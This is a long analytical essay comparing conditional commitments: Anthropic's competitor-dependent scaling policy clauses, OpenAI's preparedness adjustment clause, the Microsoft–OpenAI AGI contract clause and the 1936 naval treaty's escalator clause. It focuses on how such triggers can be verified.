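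Rivals' claims about themselves don't help much. A competitor that wants Anthropic to wait would gain by exaggerating its own safeguards or by appearing far behind, though a company raising money or recruiting usually wants to look further ahead than it is. Anthropic hopes other developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety, meaning ones that outsiders can follow. A rival able to provide one would have an unusual incentive to do so, because it might oblige Anthropic to catch up on safety before going further.

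Anthropic can still stop when no scenario applies. In April 2026 it added to the policy that it might do so, and the current text says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which leaves the choice with Anthropic. Amodei goes further in his second essay, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That commitment is also conditional, but it depends on a change of mind within the company.

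While no scenario applies, Anthropic still has the plans it says do not depend on its rivals. GovAI notes that these include keeping at least its ASL-3 protections when its models reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats. But Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as public targets and "not hard commitments".

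Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions about risk and deployment. Nobody outside the company has the right to decide whether a scenario applies. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not substantive outcomes, so the review would be unlikely to settle whether the company had "clear evidence" about a rival. Employees may be a better check, because at least 200 of them see each unredacted Risk Report, the company's regular account of the dangers its models pose, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

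### OpenAI's clause has the opposite default

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

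OpenAI's is a releasing trigger, so its safeguards stay in place if it can't tell what its rival has done, whereas the same uncertainty leaves Anthropic with no duty to delay. OpenAI's trigger is also easier to observe, because a release is public and outsiders can test whether the released model's safeguards hold. They can do much less to find out whether a company "will soon develop" a model. Since OpenAI has to announce the adjustment, the rival it accuses can respond with its own evidence.

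OpenAI still decides whether the clause applies, and it stands to gain from deciding that it does. The clause could also lower standards across the industry. If every leading company had a similar clause, a single careless release could allow all the others to weaken their safeguards, as long as these stayed somewhat stronger than those of the careless company. Each company might be right that its own adjustment adds little to the overall risk, even though the adjustments together add a lot.

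Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems create much of the risk anyway. If it makes this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

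### Whether Anthropic has met a trigger

In autumn 2026 Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met its automated-research threshold, which is relevant to the first part of the "in the lead" scenario. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

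One day before that last filing, Anthropic published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said, with some uncertainty, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the threshold covers a pace of progress that Anthropic "expects" as well as one it has observed. But they make it harder to apply Appendix A, which is about a highly capable *model* that Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or specify when they will arrive.

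Even if such a model is imminent, the duty to delay applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Amodei's public remarks suggest that Anthropic lacks this evidence. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anyone who believes that would struggle to rule out a rival catching up soon, unless "soon", which Appendix A doesn't define, means within weeks.

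Amodei said he considered the postponement of Anthropic's next training run substantial because it was meant to hold the company to a higher standard of safety, and because the company would extend it if not satisfied by January. The postponement looks more like the voluntary pause the policy permits than a duty under Appendix A.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its stock market listing. The activated part may be Anthropic's plans for the automated-research threshold, which do not depend on its rivals. The article is weak evidence that a competitor trigger was met.

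The prospectus is more credible than a company blog post because a company can face legal consequences for false statements to investors. However, the law mainly encourages companies to disclose risks. A company that warns investors of a danger is better protected if that danger later occurs, so Anthropic had some reason to report the threshold early. It would have no similar reason to say that its competitors were far behind and that it therefore had to stop.

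### A threshold that insiders find hard to read

Even with its own data, Anthropic had trouble deciding whether it had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had access to a private version and calculated that the figures there implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

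METR conducted this review as part of a broader study of the acceleration, published the same day. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues' work, concluded from their report that the threshold looked already crossed. But the interval includes values well below two, so the same evidence is also consistent with the threshold not having been crossed.

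Anthropic had also changed the definition during the year. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic revised this in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date METR examined. Under the July version, the actual pace of progress must accelerate, so a large speedup from AI tools would not be enough if other factors slowed progress by as much.

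Anthropic says it changed the threshold in July to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If progress is steady, there may be good reason to expect it to stay steady. Anthropic also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later. Still, the company changed the definition as it approached the threshold, and a competitor could not safely rely on a definition that Anthropic can change alone.

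The episode also shows how much Appendix A requires Anthropic to know about other companies. To say that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, Anthropic must apply this test to companies whose internal data it can't see. Even with privileged access, METR could not say with confidence whether Anthropic itself met the test in July.

### Was the earlier policy conditional all along?

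Some critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise when it adopted the competitor scenarios in February 2026. Karnofsky replied that he had always written about escape clauses, but that did not settle whether Anthropic's earlier promise had depended on what its rivals did.

Anthropic's current account of its old policy supports the critics. In the February version, it writes that it had committed to keeping its models' risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The main promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) does not mention rivals either. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger under which Anthropic would stop training past a set threshold unless it could be certain of safety. A board member defended dropping the rule as a decision not to keep "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

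The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

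The earlier policy was therefore conditional, but only its more careful readers would have known. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had defended such policies in a 2023 post titled *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*. People who accepted that description could reasonably have expected a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Mowshowitz asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how far the company broke its promises and how far it had benefited from people acting on them. The second question matters even if a footnote exception covers the change, because someone who took a job at Anthropic or argued against stricter regulation on the strength of the headline promise would have relied on a commitment weaker than it appeared.

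He also reports that Karnofsky now thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. This is different from arguing that the commitments were always conditional. If they were already flexible enough to allow for reckless rivals, the company had less need to replace them.

Both sides can be partly right, because the old exceptions were releasing triggers. Both before and after October 2024, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless something happened elsewhere that justified lowering them. Since February 2026, it has had to delay for the sake of the stricter industry-wide standard only if it has evidence that a competitor scenario applies. Anthropic is therefore no longer bound when it does not know what its rivals are doing, which is not a small change even though the old policy had an escape clause.

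Anthropic's reason for the change is that a company bound this way could end up holding back alone. The old footnote would have addressed this if Anthropic could tell when a rival had become dangerous. If it could not, it might have stayed bound too long, which is the missed violation that A feared. The new policy protects Anthropic from that mistake but makes the opposite one more likely, in which it fails to hold back even though its rivals would have allowed it to.

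### What embedded evaluators could check

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed another source of information, embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to AI companies. It also proposed that industry and democratic governments jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match that commitment.

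Amodei's case for evaluators inside the company starts from a limitation of the company's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that even a long report may be incomplete. An evaluator who can look around the company and talk to its staff may find what the report left out.

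In his November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages similar steps across the industry. He also wants legislation to require them. Such a law would matter for Appendix A, because an evaluator at Anthropic can't see whether OpenAI or Google is about to develop a highly capable model.

The triggers in Appendix A depend on what Anthropic believes and what evidence it has, and an evaluator with access to the company's internal messages and assessments of competitors could check both. The evaluator could find out whether executives privately thought they had a long lead while telling the public that the race was close. This would not establish the truth about the rivals, but it would make it harder for Anthropic to overlook evidence it already had.

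Anthropic could verify a rival's situation only if someone inside that company told it, or the public, whether a highly capable model is coming soon and whether the company can make a strong argument that the model's risks are contained. Evaluators' right to disclose what they find therefore matters as much as their access.

METR's study of Anthropic illustrates the difficulty of checking such conditions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the study began before the September pledge and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed it was separate from the embedded evaluators. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of their progress, and it interviewed researchers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published reports, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so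 and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would have given others a roadmap and increased the risks that worried METR.

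His argument is a commercial version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control. The data that would best show a rival how fast Anthropic is moving would also help the rival move faster. The same would be true of OpenAI's data, so each company might want to know where the other stood and still have good reasons to keep its own position secret.

Anthropic's policy already contains terms for a related group, the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. They must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They see the reports with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish criticism, including of the redactions. External review is mandatory when a report covers highly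 capable models and its public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

Similar terms would allow evaluators to publish a conclusion without the evidence behind it. One organisation could work inside several companies, apply the same test to each, and announce only whether a company was within, say, six months of a highly capable model. That might be enough for the "in the lead" scenario. A company far behind might welcome the announcement, since it could oblige Anthropic to wait, although the company would have to admit its position to customers and investors.

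If most companies that were far behind took part, another company's refusal would suggest that it was close, which is the unravelling that Milgrom described. But Appendix A does not let Anthropic's duty begin on a suspicion. It requires "clear evidence", and a company that refused to take part would prevent that, whether it was close to such a model or was far behind but valued its secrecy. Anthropic could give evaluators more influence by reversing the default and delaying unless an evaluator confirmed that a competitor was close. A competitor's refusal would then no longer release Anthropic, but the new default would leave Anthropic waiting alone whenever a competitor was close and would not let anyone confirm it.

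An evaluator's yes or no would also be only as reliable as the test. METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 spanned the threshold, even though it came from an unusually well-informed study. Two evaluators with full access to two companies could interpret the same wording differently. A narrower trigger, such as the start of a training run above a stated size, would be easier to certify but would be a weaker indicator of danger.

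Evaluators could more easily confirm what a company has done, such as Anthropic's current delay of a training run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the run's original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for the run to begin. An evaluator with access to internal plans and computing logs could check the planned and actual start dates. The evaluator could also check compliance with the rule Amodei announced in November, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. The rule doesn't cover safety and security work, so the evaluator would have to judge which research was exempt.

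Tech Trenches also notes how these promises have changed. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival joined in, which the commentator called "a pledge that never has to be kept". The November delay does not depend on rivals. It is much smaller than a coordinated slowdown, but it is a definite action that outsiders can check without knowing what several other companies were doing.

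### How far rivals may talk to each other

In the United States, antitrust law limits how far companies can avoid these difficulties by telling each other directly when they are close to a threshold. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two AI companies agreed to postpone their models, a court could see this as an agreement to limit output, one of the arrangements courts treat most severely.

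A safety motive may not make an agreement between competitors lawful under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. An agreement to share a safety technique or report security incidents would be easier to defend, since it need not limit what any company sells or when.

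An exchange of information without an agreement to slow down isn't automatically illegal, and courts look at its likely effects. Competitors' current plans are particularly sensitive. For many years, American authorities recognised a safe zone for certain surveys of prices and wages in health care, and other industries used it as a guide. The data had to be collected by a third party, be more than three months old and come from at least five providers. The authorities withdrew that guidance in 2023, but it still illustrates a cautious exchange. Appendix A would fit that model badly because Anthropic needs current information about the plans of a handful of identifiable companies.

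Appendix A is not an agreement, because Anthropic adopted it alone. But a public offer to hold back if a rival does can still attract the attention of antitrust authorities. In 2004 Valassis, one of only two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told financial analysts on a call that it would stop undercutting its rival if the rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission charged it with inviting collusion, and Valassis settled in 2006. That case was about prices, and a safety policy with a public rationale is much easier to justify. Still, the case might lead a company's lawyers to advise against making its promises to rivals more specific.

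An independent evaluator reduces the legal risk if it shares only a broad finding and the companies make their own decisions, but some risk remains because competitors can also collude through an intermediary. Government involvement would provide a firmer legal basis, and companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

Amodei's November essay proposes such a law. Its five elements are risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and measures to pace the frontier. According to Tech Trenches, one of the speed limits would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Each American company would then have the same obligation whether or not it knew what its competitors were doing. Anthropic's own policy similarly says that the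 best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

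## The clause on artificial general intelligence between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI put a conditional commitment into a contract that neither could change alone, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its promises about competitors on its own. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 (Fortune, 2025) in return for rights to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue. Some of those rights would end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that does most work better than people do. OpenAI had the models and the test results, and until October 2025 it also had the right to decide whether AGI had been achieved.

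### The original clause

When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to build a product, which it said would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which could profit from them, while OpenAI would keep AGI itself for its stated mission of benefiting all of humanity. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the condition from the 2019 wording through the later announcements.

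OpenAI later explained that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when it had "attained AGI". VentureBeat reported that an AGI system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Reaching AGI would therefore release OpenAI from having to share its newest technology with Microsoft. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes the board as having sole authority over the decision. The commentator M.G. Siegler calls the arrangement "a huge conflict of interest", although he writes that the board decided "in consultation with Microsoft". A duty to consult would not have given Microsoft a veto.

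By Ticong's account, Microsoft could have kept the models it already had but risked losing later ones, and the contract barred it from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that his company couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. GeekWire quotes him as saying Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and he wanted to secure access to the intellectual property the partnership produced.

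OpenAI never publicly declared AGI while the clause was in force. It relied on Microsoft for computing power, and a doubtful declaration would probably have ended in court. Even so, OpenAI could use the clause to threaten Microsoft whenever the two companies renegotiated.

Such a threat was more useful because nobody could say exactly what AGI was. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's case. A short news item, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's Charter has almost the same wording. The definition does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical labour counts.

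Fortune paraphrases OpenAI's public definition as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human, which is easier to satisfy than a definition that also counts physical work. As an invented example, suppose cognitive work makes up 60% of all economically valuable work, and a model outperforms people at 70% of the cognitive work and none of the physical work. The model then outperforms people at only 42% of all work (0.6 × 0.7), so it is AGI under Fortune's wording but not under the contract if the contract covers physical work.

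### A test based on profits

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had added a profit threshold in a later, undisclosed agreement, made in 2023. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion.

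Later accounts differ on the role of the $100 billion profit figure in the clause. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents it as a requirement in addition to outperforming humans, which would have protected Microsoft from an early declaration. Ticong presents a profitability threshold as an alternative to a declaration, which would have given OpenAI a second way to trigger the clause. Willison asks whether AGI now just meant $100 billion in profit. The words "only when" in the passage he quotes best fit The Decoder's reading, because they make the profits necessary without making them sufficient.

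Auditors could have confirmed profits that OpenAI had already made, but an *ability* to generate profits is a forecast, which OpenAI would have based on its own sales plans and unreleased models. The test also changed the clause's purpose by preserving Microsoft's rights until investors could expect their full return, even if OpenAI had already built a system that its board wanted to keep out of commercial use. Reaching that point could have taken many years, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

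At about the same time, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to remove the clause. Data Center Dynamics connects this with OpenAI's plans for five-gigawatt data centres, a project that could cost at least $100 billion. The clause gave OpenAI a power that it alone held, but investors will pay less for rights that the other side can end on evidence they can't see, so the clause cost OpenAI money even if OpenAI never used it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if OpenAI had known how much capital it would need, "we would have picked a different structure".

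A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, the clause already posed less risk to Microsoft than Ticong's account implies. Ticong describes further reports in July 2025 and speculation that the partnership was weakening, while the companies said little in public. These reports suggest that the companies were bargaining over the clause, but none describes a dispute over whether a particular model was AGI.

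### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025, the companies changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). Townsend's model has a similar arrangement, in which the party that wants to pay less requests an audit.

The new deal also made less depend on the trigger. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI had thus already given up the clause's original purpose, which was to keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence. AGI would still have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods. It would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to host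 OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.

| Right or payment | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Pre-AGI technology only, as OpenAI described it | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights and Azure's API exclusivity | Until AGI | Until AGI | Ended |
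| Microsoft's rights to research methods | No separate term announced | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% until 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, with a total cap |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Reportedly restricted | Allowed, with limits on computing if it uses OpenAI's technology before a declaration | Not mentioned |

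The October terms distinguish between declaring AGI and verifying it, which affects the terms that would have applied while the panel deliberated. OpenAI would have kept paying until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would have kept its research rights until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The computing limits on Microsoft applied "prior to AGI being declared", so they might have ended as soon as OpenAI made its declaration. Exclusivity would last "until" AGI, but the announcement does not specify whether a declaration was enough to end it.

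Research methods included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research. If the panel had verified AGI, Microsoft could no longer have claimed these models, so OpenAI would have had a reason to keep its best models internal.

As announced, the panel could only review a declaration by OpenAI. This protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but Microsoft had no announced way to get a ruling if OpenAI did not declare AGI. The arrangement fit the companies' incentives, because OpenAI had more to gain from declaring AGI too early than too late. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% only partly aligned their interests. If a ruling let OpenAI keep $1 billion it would otherwise have paid Microsoft, and OpenAI's value rose by that amount, Microsoft's stake would gain about $270 million, leaving Microsoft about $730 million worse off.

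OpenAI did have one reason to delay declaring AGI, since a declaration could lift the computing limits on Microsoft, a rival. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news article from that month, called Microsoft a new entrant in the race for AGI.

### Which disputes a panel can settle

Microsoft might have rejected a declaration because it had not seen OpenAI's evidence, or because it had seen the evidence and did not think it amounted to AGI. Giving Microsoft all the evidence would end a dispute of the first kind but not one about the definition. Different triggers lead to different combinations of these problems:

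| Possible trigger | Clear definition? | Who has the evidence? | What a panel could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has made $100 billion in profit | Yes, given agreed accounting rules | OpenAI | Confirmation, which an auditor could also give |
| A released model outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No | Largely anyone who tests it | A ruling on what the words mean |
| An unreleased model does so | No | OpenAI | Access to the evidence and a ruling on what the words mean |
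| The year 2030 has ended | Yes | Everyone | Nothing |

If OpenAI gave the panel full access to its unreleased models and test results, the panel could solve the problem of one-sided evidence. Its review would make an observable fact verifiable without requiring OpenAI to show Microsoft everything the panel saw.

The panel could choose a meaning for AGI only after OpenAI's declaration. Its ruling would end the dispute if the contract made it binding, but the companies could not have predicted that ruling, and another panel might have ruled differently on the same evidence. Siegler doubts that experts could define AGI when nobody else can, though he thinks the panel gave the decision a better structure. To remove the ambiguity, the companies would have had to agree beforehand on a list of occupations, a comparison group and a pass mark. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set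 their own rules for AGI*, Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they did not agree on a definition or a timeline.

The companies said the panel would be independent and expert, and specified when it would act and which rights depended on its finding. They did not announce its members, who would choose them, what evidence they could demand, how long they could take, whether either company could appeal, or what standard of proof would apply. A panel that was 65% confident that AGI had been achieved would have to verify it under a "more likely than not" standard but refuse under "beyond reasonable doubt".

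The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objects that there were no public standards and no independent oversight, and concludes that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. The criticism of the secrecy is fair. The conclusion is less certain, because the contract may have contained detailed confidential rules, and companies with opposing interests often agree on a neutral arbitrator. Microsoft could presumably read any such rules, so the secrecy mainly affected the public, which could not tell whether a ruling would mean anything outside the contract.

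### Dates instead of AGI

The panel arrangement was still in place on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's rival in cloud computing. That day, OpenAI (2026) said in *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same. OpenAI did not publish the definition or name a panel.

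Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the contract again. According to *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft keeps a licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, and it pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

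The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the clause is no longer in force "as far as I can tell", while The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports its removal as a fact. This is the natural reading for the licence and the revenue share, because both now have end dates and no technological condition. The companies did not mention the research rights or the computing limits on Microsoft's own AGI work, so outsiders can't tell whether AGI still affects those terms.

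OpenAI and Microsoft both said, in the same words, that they wanted to simplify the partnership, and cited flexibility, certainty and "greater predictability". The Decoder relays a more specific cause from The Information, which is that OpenAI planned to offer its products on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft was concerned that this could violate the Azure contract. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with both Amazon's and Google's cloud services. If The Information is right, a disagreement about cloud sales, which everyone could see, led the companies to renegotiate, and they settled the AGI clause at the same time. Their stated wish for certainty is consistent with their having found the clause unworkable, but doesn't prove it.

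OpenAI was released from exclusivity immediately, without having to declare that it had achieved AGI, and such a declaration can no longer end Microsoft's revenue share. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Information's figures.

In return, Microsoft accepted a cap on the revenue share and perhaps an earlier end to the payments. *Microsoft Locks In 20% Of OpenAI's Revenue Until 2032* (Lahiri, 2026) cites The Information's report that the October deal had extended the payments to 2032. OpenAI did not give that date in its October announcement but said the payments would be spread over a longer period, so 2032 may have been the final limit or only the date of the last delayed payment.

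If 2032 was the limit, Microsoft exchanged up to six years of payments after 2026, which AGI could have cut short, for four that it could not. Suppose the payments are equal each year, and that at the start of each year there is a probability *q* that the panel verifies AGI and ends them. The expected number of years of payment under the old terms is

(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … + (1 − *q*)⁶

This comes to about 5.0 years if *q* is 5%, 4.0 years if *q* is about 11.5%, and 3.0 years if *q* is 20%. If Microsoft thought the yearly risk was 20% and OpenAI thought it was 5%, both would prefer four certain years, because Microsoft would expect to gain a year of payments and OpenAI would expect to save one. If their beliefs were reversed, both would prefer the old terms. The real calculation would also include the cap and the growth of OpenAI's revenue, which makes later years more valuable. The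 companies can agree on a date without agreeing on what AGI is or when it will arrive.

Anyone can check whether 2030 or 2032 has ended, and OpenAI can no longer reduce its payments by calling a model AGI. But these dates don't depend on when AGI is built. If OpenAI built it in 2028, Microsoft would keep its licence for four more years and its revenue share for two. The licence would also end after 2032 even if nobody had built AGI by then.

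The dates work well for dividing money between two companies, but the 2019 clause was also supposed to keep AGI available for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's safety framework would still apply to AGI, but it deals with safeguards and does not limit who may profit. The people the 2019 clause was meant to benefit were not parties to the contract, so Microsoft and OpenAI could replace the clause without their consent.

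## The naval treaty of 1936 and Japan's undisclosed battleships

The United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty on 25 March 1936. Its trigger depended on the ships of a country outside the agreement, whereas the AGI clause depended on what one of its own parties had built. Japan had walked out of the conference, so it did not have to limit its shipbuilding or tell the others about it.

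The treaty limited the size and armament of each ship but not the number of ships, an approach diplomats called qualitative limitation. Japan wanted quantitative limits first, with the same upper limit for all the main fleets, which would have let it match the American and British navies.

### The limits and the ways out

Article 4 of the treaty, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited battleships to a "standard displacement" of 35,000 tons, the weight of the ship with its crew, weapons and stores but without fuel. It also limited their guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but the maximum would rise to 16 inches if Japan or any other party to the 1922 naval treaty had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest.

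Everyone could see whether this trigger had occurred, because it depended on whether Japan agreed to the limit, not on the size of its guns. Silence counted as refusal. Japan declined the limit on 27 March 1937, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard, 1937), and the limit rose to 16 inches. Waiting for Japan's answer still affected Britain, which had laid down two battleships with 14-inch guns that January. The United States started its next battleships later and gave them 16-inch guns.

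Article 25, the "escalator clause", was harder to apply. It released the parties if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits. The article set no standard of proof and named nobody to decide whether this had happened. Each party could depart from the limits as far as it thought its security required, but it had to follow a procedure:

1. It notified the other parties, stating precisely what it proposed to do and why.
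2. The parties consulted, with the aim of keeping the departures as small as possible.
3. Three months after the first notice, every party could depart from the limits, including those that had given no notice, unless they had agreed otherwise.

Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances that, in a party's opinion, materially affected its security. That condition was much easier to meet, but meeting it freed the party only from the building programme it had announced for the current year, not from the 35,000-ton limit.

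### Reports, a request and a refusal

The first warnings about Japan's battleships were good. In December 1936, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1936) reported that foreign naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons. The British ambassador had also told Grew in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. In about April 1937, the British naval attaché asked Japan directly, giving its navy minister a copy of Britain's naval estimates and requesting similar information in return. He had received no reply by June, according to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*.

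*Strong Cruisers*, a newspaper article in New Zealand's digital archive Papers Past, reported that by early 1938 officials in Washington were convinced Japan was building or planning one or two battleships of 43,000 tons, "largely for show purposes". Time gave the rumoured figure as 46,000 tons.

On 5 February 1938 the American, British and French ambassadors delivered notes in Tokyo asking for assurances that Japan would keep to the limits. Britain asked for an answer by 20 February. If Japan did not reply or did not give the assurances, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorised ships over the limits (extract in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes*, 1938). Britain would then resume its freedom of action in consultation with the other treaty powers. On 7 February Eden told Parliament that there had been "persistent and cumulative reports" of such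 ships (Hansard, 1938).

Japan refused on 12 February to supply the information. According to Eden in Hansard, it also turned down a British offer to discuss future limits on tonnage and guns. Papers Past's *Details Refused* reports that Japan's reply specifically rejected the inference Britain had announced, saying there was no logic in assuming that Japan was building oversized ships merely because it would not supply information.

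### Release without proof

The treaty powers now had to decide whether they could use Article 25. At a meeting in London on 1 March, the French representative said his government had been unable to "ascertain with certainty" that Japan was building such ships, according to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. France had reason to demand good evidence because it feared that larger battleships would spread to its neighbours.

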